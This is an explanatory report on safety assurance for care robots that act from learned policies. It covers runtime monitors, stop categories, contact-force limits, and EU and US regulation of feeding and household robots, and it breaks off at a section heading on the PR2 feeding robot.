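# Safety assurance for care robots that act from learned policies: runtime monitors, stop rules and human oversight

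## Care robots, learned policies and why their safety is hard to show

A care robot gives physical help to a person who is old, ill or disabled. It may bring a spoon to the mouth, pull a sleeve over an arm, fetch a cup or lift someone out of bed. Engineers used to program these movements by hand or have a person steer the robot. Increasingly, they come from a learned policy, a neural network that maps what the robot senses to its next movements. The network learns from recorded or simulated examples and contains no rules that an inspector could read line by line.

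Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. With a conventional controller, much of that evidence comes from the design, because an inspector can trace which input leads to which output. Inspectors cannot trace a learned policy this way, so engineers put much of their effort into safeguards around it. They add runtime monitors (programs that check the robot while it moves and determine whether it may continue), safety filters (components that replace an unsafe command before it reaches the motors), stop rules, and people who can take over.

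Finishing the task, detecting that the task is going wrong, and not hurting anyone are three different things that are easily confused. A robot can fail at its task without harming anyone, for example by dropping a spoonful of soup on the floor. It can also hurt someone by pressing the spoon into the roof of their mouth, and this would usually still count as a success because the robot delivered the soup.

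### The person at the other end

People with little use of their arms can already use commercial robot arms that attach to a wheelchair. The user drives the arm with a joystick, one axis at a time, switching modes to turn the wrist and again to close the gripper. A learned policy that carries out "bring me the cup" in one go would save them a lot of work, but the policy would then control the last few centimetres of the movement instead of the user. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, a voice-controlled wheelchair arm, point out that the arm moves toward the user's body while the user often cannot physically intervene. A factory worker can step back from a robot, but someone with a high spinal cord injury cannot, and may not be able to reach a stop button either.

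Some users could not stop a robot with a voice command. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes an interface for people who are severely paralysed and unable to speak. They select an object by looking at it through an augmented-reality display and choose an action by imagining a movement, which electrodes on the scalp detect.

The tasks differ in what the user's body does while the robot works. In feeding, the robot puts a hard object into the user's mouth. In dressing, the user may move. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) notes that people with mobility impairments often struggle to hold an arm in a convenient position for long, so its learned policy had to cope with arms that moved during 264 dressing trials with 12 participants. Fetching can also be dangerous, as when the robot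 brings a hot drink to the user's face, though it seems the mildest of the four tasks.

Of the care tasks, lifting patients is the furthest from solved. *护工不是人* (脑极体, 2026), a commentary on robots in elder care, reports that RIBA and Robear, two patient-lifting robots built by the Japanese research institute RIKEN, never got past the prototype stage. It raises the questions of how much force a machine weighing tens of kilograms should use on a person with brittle bones, and what the machine should do if that person takes fright and struggles. Answering them requires data on physical contact with people, and no company can let a robot make ten thousand mistakes on people to collect it.

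### Copying demonstrations

The simplest way to train a policy for such tasks is behaviour cloning, which means copying the actions in recorded human demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task while a computer records, many times a second, what the cameras and joint sensors measured (the observation *o*) and what command the person gave (the action *a*). Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ until its output π_θ(*o*) lies as close as possible to the recorded action. One common choice is to minimise

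average of ‖π_θ(*o*) − *a*‖² over all recorded pairs (*o*, *a*).

This is curve fitting on a large scale. The formula has no term for pain or for force on the skin, and an error of a given size counts the same in empty air as it does at the person's lips.

A robot can learn a task from a small number of demonstrations. Xiao and Cossovich used 50 for each pairing of an object with a destination, such as the cup and the user's mouth. They needed so few because they fine-tuned an already trained vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Developers typically make a VLA by taking a model that already connects pictures with text and training it further on robot data. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) caution in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that recognising an object and choosing a movement the robot can carry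 out remain separate requirements.

*Helix*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a system in which a slower network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. In the successor model, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast network takes input from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and the position of the body, and sends commands to every joint from legs to fingers. An inspector trying to find out why a finger closed would have to start from all of those inputs together.

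Developers still train VLAs mainly to predict actions. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) reports better results from the same amount of training when a good part of it went into other targets, such as predicting what the cameras would record next. Adding such targets may make a policy more capable, but the training objective still does not account for harm.

Many of these networks produce an action chunk, which is a short sequence of commands, instead of a single movement. The robot carries out each chunk before, or while, the network computes the next one. A chunk is a list of *H* × *D* numbers, for *H* time steps and *D* quantities to command at each step. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines a VLA with a joystick for people with motor impairments. Its robot could update its plan 8 times a second when it waited for each chunk before moving on, and 15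 times a second when the network computed the next chunk during the movement.

The delay matters because the robot is acting on an old picture. At 8 updates a second, it may not respond to a turn of the head for an eighth of a second or more. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that more frequent re-planning helped the company's robots correct themselves when a parcel shifted or a grasp landed badly. At the other extreme, the feeding robot in *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2026) locates the tray and the mouth before it starts to move. It learns its spoon motion from demonstration, as an equation with an adjustable end point, but that end point does not change if the mouth moves after the motion starts.

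### Small errors that add up

A cloned policy works best in situations like those in its recordings. Distribution shift occurs when the robot meets situations unlike those in its training data, which happens often in homes. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, considers this the biggest challenge in the field, since every home has different objects in different places and a robot must know to pick up a spoon by the handle even if it has never encountered that spoon. Xiao and Cossovich saw a milder form of the problem with a fixed tray, where their delivery rate varied with the lighting and background. Changes in the user, such as fatigue, a tremor or a new neck brace, can also make a meal unlike the recorded ones.

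The policy can also bring the shift about by itself. Each movement alters what the cameras pick up next, so a slightly wrong movement leads to a slightly unfamiliar image, for which the next movement is likely to be a little worse. The demonstrator rarely made that first mistake, and so rarely showed how to recover from it. This is compounding error. Suppose the policy has a chance of only 0.1% at each step of leaving the states it knows. The chance that it has left them at some point in 1,000 steps is

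1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. At 200 movements a second, 1,000 steps take five seconds.

The calculation is crude. It treats the steps as independent, and leaving familiar states is not necessarily a failure, because a policy with varied training may return to them. Action chunks also change the result. With 50 movements to a chunk, the network makes only 20 decisions in those 1,000 steps, and if each still carried a 0.1% risk, the total would fall to about 2%. But there is no reason for the risk per decision to stay the same when each decision covers 50 movements, and longer chunks make the robot slower to react to the person. The 63% is therefore not a forecast for any real robot, but the calculation does show why a policy that looks nearly perfect at every step can still leave familiar states during one meal.

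The errors are also unevenly distributed. Song and colleagues observe that a VLA often picks the right object and plans a sensible route, then fails at the moment of contact by letting go too early or colliding too hard. The VLA they built on, π0.5, succeeded in about 47% of trials on RoboArena, a benchmark of robot manipulation. Contact failures are a greater concern for a robot that feeds or dresses someone than for one that sorts toys, because contact makes up most of the job and the robot is touching a person's skin.

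### Where learned policies stand at the end of 2026

The best public measure of household ability comes from Figure, which had its humanoids do three chores in 30 homes it rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure published the results on 17 September 2026 in "Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization", and its chief executive announced the report the same day (Adcock, 2026). *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives the counts for each chore, along with those for a second policy that had the same task training but no earlier training on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour.

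| Chore | What counted as complete | Without the human-behaviour data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |

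"Zero-shot" in the title means that the robots had never been in these homes or handled these objects. Each chore still had its own policy, which Figure had fine-tuned on that chore in other places. For new homes and objects, the result is a large advance in handling distribution shift. There was no partial credit, and the robots started from whatever mess the staff had made.

This result is much weaker evidence about safety, partly because the beds were empty. Figure also ended a trial and counted it as a failure whenever a person had to step in for safety reasons. That is a strict and sensible way to measure task completion, but the 183 failed trials count a towel left beside the basket the same way as a robot that someone had to stop, so the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

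In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated six household tasks and placed only laundry folding and bedroom tidying at "validated in lab". Warehouse picking robots do far better, with over 99% reliability, but Amazon's Vulcan, one of the review's main examples, works in a zone that people do not enter. Rivière and Denain also argue that reliability on any one task matters less in a home than the range of things a robot can do. That seems right for laundry, since a badly folded shirt harms no one, but it does not carry over to feeding, where a mistake with the spoon can injure someone.

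In care, learned policies are at the stage of trials and announcements. APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a press release, reports that an operator of Japanese retirement homes is investing ¥300 million in a maker of humanoid robots intended to assist care staff, after experimental work that began in July 2026. 苏 (2026) reports in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* that Chinese developers expect that within three to five years the first home robots will patrol, fetch, tidy and give older people non-medical help. The tasks listed do not include feeding, dressing or lifting.

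A limited search in December 2026 found no published trial in which disabled or elderly people tested a policy cloned from demonstrations. Two projects come close. VoiceGuard used such a policy and completed 16 of 20 deliveries, but only laboratory members took part, and a study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review in November 2026. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studied how people with paralysis want a robot to behave in a kitchen, but a human operator controlled the arm remotely so that it would perform consistently. The study also deliberately left out feeding and direct handovers. Tests with healthy volunteers can show that a robot reaches the mouth, but not what happens when the person has a spasm or cannot turn away.

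### Hazards, risks and ways to stop

Engineers who certify machines define a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a fork near an eye. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so a soft spoon and a metal fork can present the same hazard but different risks. A safety function is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk. This includes the circuit that stops an arm when it pushes too hard, but not a policy's ability to scoop peas.

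Engineers express how dependable a safety function must be as a performance level. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), and ties each to the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the function unable to do its job. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, uses the same terms. Level d allows a probability between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. The higher probability corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous running. Engineers can calculate these probabilities for relays, sensors and duplicated circuits because they know how often the parts fail. Nobody has comparable figures for a neural network controlling a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is a strong reason to keep the safety function outside the learned policy.

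A safe state is a condition in which the robot can remain without endangering anyone. Standing still is not always one: an arm that freezes with a fork between someone's teeth has stopped, and the person is still in danger. The robot triggers a protective stop itself when a safety condition is broken, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop with a dedicated control. Either way, the designer has to settle what happens to the motors, and for this IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

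- **Category 0** cuts the power at once. The arm coasts, sags or locks, depending on its brakes.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt under power and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled halt and keeps the power on, so that the motors can go on holding a position.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. VoiceGuard, a research prototype, has a stop that works but is still far from meeting this framework. The arm halted on all 20 spoken stop commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds measured from the end of the spoken word. An arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second covers about five centimetres in that time. A word detector on a laptop sent the command to the arm's controller without using a cloud service or large model. Xiao and Cossovich do not assign the stop a category or a performance level, and 20 trials are far too few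 to establish the latter.

The right stop category depends on what the robot is holding up. When power is lost, a feeding arm may drop a spoon, while a lifting robot without adequate brakes may drop the patient. A robot that balances on two legs falls over because its motors keep it upright.

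## What safety standards and laws require of a care robot

In both Europe and the United States, the rules that apply to a robot depend mainly on what its maker says it is for. This has to be settled before a designer can look up which stops the robot needs. For example, one company might make two robots whose arms have the same motors and are controlled by a learned policy. One is an arm that clamps to a powered wheelchair and feeds people who cannot lift a spoon. The other is a humanoid, sold to the general public, that tidies, folds laundry and brings drinks.

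### Machine or medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as compensating for an injury or disability. Regulators judge the intended purpose from the label, instructions and sales material. The feeding arm is therefore a medical device. The company sells the humanoid for housework, so it is not a medical device, even if an owner with weak hands comes to depend on it. It would probably become one, with no change to its hardware or network, if the company began to advertise that it feeds people with paralysis.

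Many care tasks lie between these two cases. *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, a consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body, lists help with getting out of bed, bathing and dressing among the jobs of personal care robots, which are not medical devices. Because old age is not a disease, a dressing robot for older people who would like some help can be classed as a machine, but the same robot for people with tetraplegia would probably be a medical device. Makers therefore have some choice over which rules apply, depending on how they describe the robot's intended use.

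Medical status may not be the stricter route for the feeding arm. The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Devices in class IIa and above must involve a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products) before sale. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares conformity alone. Powered wheelchairs are in class I, and a feeding arm most likely is too, since the higher classes mainly cover devices that treat the body with energy, deliver medicines, guide diagnosis or stay in the body for longer. The spoon counts as "invasive" because it enters the mouth, but brief use with a class I device does not raise the class. A feature that monitored swallowing to guide treatment could raise it.

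The Medical Device Regulation requires a medical device that is also a machine to meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the regulation's own. The machinery rules on control systems therefore still apply to the arm, even if the company calls it a medical device.

### The 2014 standard for personal care robots

Standards are voluntary, but European law gives them weight. If the European Commission has listed a standard as harmonised, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For the humanoid, the natural choice is ISO 13482, published as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers three types of robot:

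- **Mobile servant robots** move around and handle objects.
- **Physical assistant robots** help a person to move, as an exoskeleton does.
- **Person carrier robots** transport people.

The humanoid is a mobile servant if it only brings drinks. If the company adds helping the owner out of a chair, the robot also has the hazards of a physical assistant.

ISO 13482 covers physical contact between robots and people but excludes medical devices, so it does not apply to the feeding arm. The arm's designers would instead use IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, and probably IEC 80601-2-78, which covers medical robots that compensate for impaired movement.

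ISO 13482 sets an order for reducing the risk from each hazard. The designer first tries to remove the hazard through the design, for example with a light arm, rounded edges, weak motors and a lid on the cup. The designer then adds protective measures, such as a force sensor that stops the arm. Information for the user, including warnings and training, deals only with the risk that remains, so a maker cannot rely on a warning in the manual to make up for an arm that hits hard. Training the policy to move gently resembles a design measure but gives less assurance, because nobody can yet prove that a network will always be gentle in the way a designer can prove that a motor is weak.

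The standard treats the emergency stop and the protective stop as separate functions, and the risk assessment determines how reliable each must be. The standard also counts loss of power as a hazard, which matters for an arm holding a hot drink over someone's lap. The stopping place can matter too, as in the BSI brochure's example of a person carrier, which should stop where the passenger can get off safely.

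Another clause of ISO 13482 deals with wrong autonomous decisions. Suppose the humanoid mistakes a bottle of cleaning fluid for the orange juice. Its movement may be perfectly smooth, and no force sensor will detect anything unusual. Under the standard, the designer can reduce this risk by making the decision more reliable, for example with better object recognition. The designer can also limit the harm a wrong decision can do, for example by keeping the robot out of the cupboard under the sink. For a learned policy, the second approach is much easier to defend because the evidence does not depend on what the network will do with a bottle it has never encountered.

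### The revision for service robots

There was little experience with real products in 2014. BSI's *ISO/PWI 13482*, the proposal for the revision, says that the first edition did not distinguish enough between robot types and did not fully reflect which components manufacturers could buy. A requirement that no available sensor can meet is useless, but the limits of available components could also be used to argue for weaker requirements.

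ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft that national standards bodies voted on between August and November 2024, covers personal and professional use, explicitly includes stationary robots, and still excludes medical devices. It adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that ride in lifts, and it treats wearable robots in much more detail. It drops the clauses on person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people. It may therefore set no requirements for a humanoid carrying its owner from the bed to a chair, depending on whether a few steps across a bedroom count as transport.

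The clause most relevant to a robot with a learned policy covers autonomous decisions and actions. It takes up less than two pages of the draft, compared with about ten for the chapter on wearable robots. The draft also has clauses on stopping, speed, force control and restarting after a stop, and a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform.

The revision reached the final-draft stage on 24 July 2025, according to ISO's catalogue. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as awaiting formal approval, and a search in December 2026 found no notice of publication, so the 2014 edition remains current. Another ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots, but in April 2026 it was only a working draft. According to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, no current standard fully covers the risk of falls by home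 humanoids that balance on two legs.

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, objects to the revision. Lee argues that the robot changes what the person does, and the person's reaction changes what the robot senses and does next. If an owner flinches from a spoon, the target moves, and the robot arm's correction may cause another flinch. On this view, safety depends on how the robot and person interact, so measuring the robot alone cannot establish it. Lee also argues that the revision recognises such hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them, and has no means of enforcement.

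The 2024 draft has verification clauses for most hazards and example methods for testing braking distance and the boarding of lifts. A separate technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes safety tests for the 2014 edition, though technical reports are not binding. IEEE Spectrum's introduction to the interview is too broad in stating that the update sets no limits and proposes no testing methods at all. Lee's narrower claim is better supported. The draft has a short verification clause for autonomous decisions, but none of its technical annexes is devoted to testing them, or to what happens when a person and a robot keep reacting to each other.

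The complaint about enforcement seems misplaced, because ISO cannot enforce anything. Enforcement depends on the law and on the authorities that inspect products on the market. The demand for test methods is fairer, and some researchers have tried to meet it for single tasks. Ahn and Moon (2023) describe a Korean standard that combines safety requirements for care robots with methods of verifying them, and they apply it to a feeding robot. The December search found no published reply to Lee from the ISO committee.

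Lee also asks whose body counts as normal in the standard. Older adults are often the intended users, but the working groups do not systematically include them, and older people's gait and reactions may differ a good deal from those of the people engineers have measured.

### How hard a robot may press

The contact-force limits in ISO/TS 15066 were written for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, not for care robots. When ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, appeared in 2014, ISO noted that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for collisions. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, supplied a table of limits in 2016. *Robots that interact with humans*, a review of safety technologies and standards, accordingly discusses ISO/TS 15066 with factory robots and treats ISO 13482 separately. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218,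 the industrial robot standard, incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066.

The specification sets separate limits for quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part against something and the pressure lasts, and transient contact, in which the robot bumps into a body part that can recoil. The transient limits are twice the quasi-static ones, except at the head, where the specification gives no transient limit.

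| Body region | Force limit, trapped | Force limit, brief bump | Care task that involves contact there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | none given | Feeding, shaving |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | Dressing, lifting |
| Upper arm | 150 N | 300 N | Dressing |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | Handing over a cup |

Sixty-five newtons is about the weight of a 6.6 kg object. There are also limits on pressure, which often matter more. At the face the limit is 110 newtons per square centimetre. If the tips of a fork touch the skin over a total of four square millimetres, the pressure reaches that limit at

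110 N/cm² × 0.04 cm² = 4.4 N,

less than a tenth of the force limit. A maker who checked only the force would allow far too much.

The specification also turns the force limits into speed limits. It models the contact as a spring: the moving parts of the robot, with effective mass *m*_R, meet a body part with effective mass *m*_H and stiffness *k*. The highest permissible relative speed is

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R,

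and *F* is the force limit. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. With an arm whose effective mass is 6 kg, *μ* is about 5.2 kg, and a limit of 280 N gives roughly 0.78 metres per second. Speed is proportional to the force limit in this formula, so if a frail person could tolerate only half the force, the arm would have to move at half the speed. Nobody in the standards world has fixed what that lower force should be.

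There is good reason to doubt that the table fits the people who use care robots. Its pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they began to feel pain. The specification took the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so three-quarters of those thresholds were at or below the limit. That is defensible for factory workers, because pain begins well before injury and a worker can pull away. Someone with a spinal cord injury may feel no pain at the point of contact to warn them of injury. Older people can have brittle bones and skin that tears easily. A user sitting against a headrest or backrest cannot pull away, so even a bump may be closer to a trapping contact, which has a lower limit.

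The specification suits feeding least of all. Designers are supposed to prevent contact with the face, eyes and throat wherever reasonably practicable, but a feeding arm touches the mouth at every bite. The table has no entry for lips, tongue or palate. A maker can still use the figures as upper limits for any care robot, but complying with them would not show that a feeding arm is safe.

The draft revision of ISO 13482 refers to other standards for the speed at which people approach a machine and for human body dimensions. In a footnote, the revision committee tells designers to consider whether these figures apply to the intended users, especially elderly people and children, but it leaves each manufacturer to find better ones.

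### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the main European law for the humanoid will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Its Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, several of which are for machines that act on their own.

The control system must be designed so that faults in its hardware or logic do not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If the robot has "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying levels of autonomy, the control system must also keep it from acting outside its defined task and movement space, record data on its software's safety-related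 decisions, and allow people to correct the robot at all times.

The task and movement space are easy to define for a feeding arm, which needs only the plate, the mouth and the space between them. They are much harder to define for the humanoid, because the company sells it as able to work anywhere in the house. Lee writes in IEEE Spectrum that tightening the conditions until the home resembles a factory would make the robot much less useful. The company could still define the space by exclusion, forbidding the stairs, the hob and any contact above the owner's shoulders.

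Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information from it remotely, including an alert when a dangerous situation is developing. The supervisor can control the machine only by stopping it, starting it or moving it to a safe position. The humanoid is mobile, so its maker has to work out who would supervise it. The choice is obvious in a factory or on a farm, but in a private flat the only person present may be the one the robot is helping.

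Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also respond appropriately to people and communicate what it is about to do and why. Someone waiting for a spoonful of food, for example, may want to know whether the arm is about to move. It is harder to see how a network that outputs joint movements could give a truthful reason for them.

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment alone. The exceptions include six categories in Annex I, Part A, which a notified body must assess. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists them. Most are ordinary workshop hazards, such as vehicle lifts, but the fifth is safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The sixth is machinery with such systems built in. For this category, the notified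 body examines only those systems, so the manufacturer would still assess the rest of the robot.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and lawyers and consultants disagree about what it means. Almost every learned policy on a robot today is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed after training until the next software update. A frozen network that monitors the distance to a person's face and stops the arm would perform a safety function by machine learning, but a notified body must assess it only if its behaviour also counts as self-evolving.

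Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that a system whose parameters are frozen after training still counts as self-evolving, because its behaviour evolved during training and the result shows in operation. Lawmakers were worried about unpredictable and complex behaviour, which comes from training whether or not the system keeps learning after sale. In practice, if freezing the parameters were enough to leave the category, nearly every manufacturer could do so, and the rule would apply to hardly anyone.

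On the opposite reading, a frozen network is not self-evolving, because in ordinary language a self-evolving system is one that changes while it is in use. Given the same input and the same random numbers, a frozen network produces the same output, so a laboratory can test the same version that customers will receive. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) supports this reading by treating "adaptiveness after deployment" as something an AI system *may* have, which implies that a system can be AI without it. The word "self-evolving" would also be unnecessary in the Machinery Regulation if the regulation were meant to cover everything made by machine learning.

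The wording supports the narrow reading, although the purpose supports the broad one. A court may eventually have to decide. A manufacturer that wrongly relied on the narrow reading would have sold robots without a compulsory assessment, so it is more cautious to plan for a notified body or to avoid the question by using no machine learning in the safety function. The dispute also affects the duties to record decisions and to keep within a defined space, because they use the same term.

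The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the regulation defines "substantial modification" and that anyone who modifies machinery will have to assess the risk. Whoever makes a change, including a software update, can become the legal manufacturer if the original manufacturer did not plan the change and it creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures. A care home that fine-tuned the humanoid's policy on its own residents could therefore become its legal manufacturer.

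### What the AI Act still requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is either a product that certain EU laws require to undergo a third-party conformity assessment or a safety component of such a product.

Until the summer of 2026, machinery was among the products to which all of the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only Article 6(1) and a few other provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and the human oversight requirement is not one of them. The aim was to stop the Act and the Machinery Regulation from overlapping. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a note from a French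 occupational-safety body, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

The AI requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary that reprints Article 3 of the amending regulation, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. Article 3 provides that the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts adding the requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and recital 42 also describes this as a requirement. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

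The Commission must adopt a delegated act, but the act may not enter into force, because the Parliament or the Council can block it by objecting within two months. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The new rules may therefore oblige the manufacturer of a humanoid used in a nursing home to make oversight possible without obliging the home to provide a trained person.

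The amending regulation also rewrote the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. A learned policy that moves a fork towards a face seems to belong in the second group, whatever the maker calls it. To be high-risk, it must also meet the second condition, a compulsory third-party assessment. If the humanoid's safety functions contain no machine learning, its maker will not normally need a notified body. The policy then falls outside the high-risk category, and the AI requirements that the Commission must write will not apply to it.

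Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the high-risk duties still apply to them directly, from 2 August 2028. The two conditions also apply to them. If the feeding arm is in class I and needs no notified body, it is not high-risk. If the swallowing monitor moves it into class IIa, the company must comply with all the high-risk duties, including Article 14 on human oversight, which the 2026 amendments did not change.

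Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or override its output. The design must also take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The overseer must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Cutting the feeding arm's power while the spoon is in the user's mouth might not be enough on its own to satisfy this requirement. The article does not specify whether the overseer is the user, a relative or someone at a remote desk, and experiments are needed to find out whether any of them could react in time.

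Even these duties may be reduced for medical devices. The European Union's amending regulation requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which of the high-risk requirements can be limited where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission may consider Article 14 as one of these. A grace period also lets companies keep selling new units of models that were on the market before the duties begin, as long as the design does not change significantly. If a maker keeps retraining a robot's policy, whether the grace period still applies will depend on what counts as a significant change.

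### The route through the FDA

In the United States, regulation depends just as much on the maker's stated purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or mitigate a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. It judges that intent mainly from labels and advertising. The humanoid is sold for housework, so it is a consumer product. No federal agency has to approve it before sale, but the company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about any defect that could create a substantial hazard.

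The FDA would regulate the feeding arm, but the arm's regulatory route is uncertain. The agency's class I category "daily activity assist device" covers eating, dressing and transfer aids for patients, and products in it can go on sale without a premarket submission. But the category describes modified adaptors and utensils, and a device loses the exemption if it works by a fundamentally different technology from others of its type. A robot arm controlled by a neural network has the same purpose as a modified utensil but works very differently, so it may not qualify.

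If the exemption does not hold, the company's likely first option is a 510(k) submission showing that the arm is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. If there is no suitable comparison, it can file a De Novo request, in which the FDA assesses a new kind of device of low or moderate risk and sets the controls that it and later devices must meet. The De Novo route is slower, but it could produce binding requirements written for this kind of robot, which Lee finds missing from the ISO revision.

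American law also covers retraining. Since the end of 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing which changes it intends to make to the model and how it will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. This deals with planned updates to a frozen network more directly than the European argument about self-evolution, but it helps only makers whose devices go through FDA review.

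### Keeping the learned policy outside the safety function

European machinery law gives the humanoid's maker a strong reason to separate the robot's safety functions from its learned policy. The policy proposes each movement, while a separate controller with conventional code and duplicated sensors enforces limits on speed, force and workspace, and stops the motors if the robot exceeds them. Because only this controller performs safety functions and it contains no machine learning, the maker avoids compulsory assessment by a notified body, the dispute over how the law treats frozen networks and, most likely, the coming AI requirements.

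The law treats the feeding arm differently, because its medical class depends on its purpose and not on how it uses machine learning. The incentive to put safety controls outside the learned policy comes instead from the software standard, IEC 62304. It classifies medical software by the worst harm its failure could cause, and it requires more documentation and testing for the higher classes. Manufacturers can take account of risk controls outside the software when they assign the class. If an independent force limiter would prevent serious injury whatever the policy did, the policy can be placed in a lower class.

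A learned policy stays outside the safety functions only if the company's risk assessment does not rely on it. Suppose the assessment states that injury to the lips is unlikely because the policy has learned to slow down two centimetres from the mouth. The company is then relying on the policy to reduce a risk, which makes the policy part of a safety function. To keep it out, the assessment has to assume that the policy may send any command at any moment and show that the remaining parts still keep the user safe.

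This is sound engineering, but it has an odd result. A camera network that recognises a face and slows the arm may need outside assessment because its job is to protect someone, while the network that moves the fork towards that face may need none. A maker might therefore leave out a learned detector that would have prevented injuries. Conventional sensors cannot always replace it. A force limit of 4.4 N is the same for a lip and an eyelid, and the sensor measures force only after the fork touches the person.

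## Two feeding robots: a learned anomaly detector and a simple watchdog

Most commercial feeding robots carry a spoon to a fixed point in front of the face, and the user leans forward to take the food. People who cannot lean forward need a robot that finds the mouth and brings the food to it. Two American university teams built such robots and tried them with disabled users, but they protected those users in different ways. Charles Kemp's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which published its main papers on the subject between 2016 and 2019, trained a detector on the forces, sounds and movements of normal feeding, and the robot stopped when the signals departed from the normal pattern. A University of Washington team, which published its design in March 2025, relied on fixed force limits, a short program that checks the safety equipment, and the user's control over the arm.

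Both robots brought food to the mouth along planned paths rather than with a learned policy, and used machine learning for other tasks. The trials therefore provide evidence about the safeguards, but only indirect evidence about learned movement. They are still worth studying closely because few robots of this kind have ever reached users' homes, according to *Towards In-Home Deployments of Physically Assistive Robots*, a 2025 doctoral thesis on the Washington robot.

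### How the PR2 fed people

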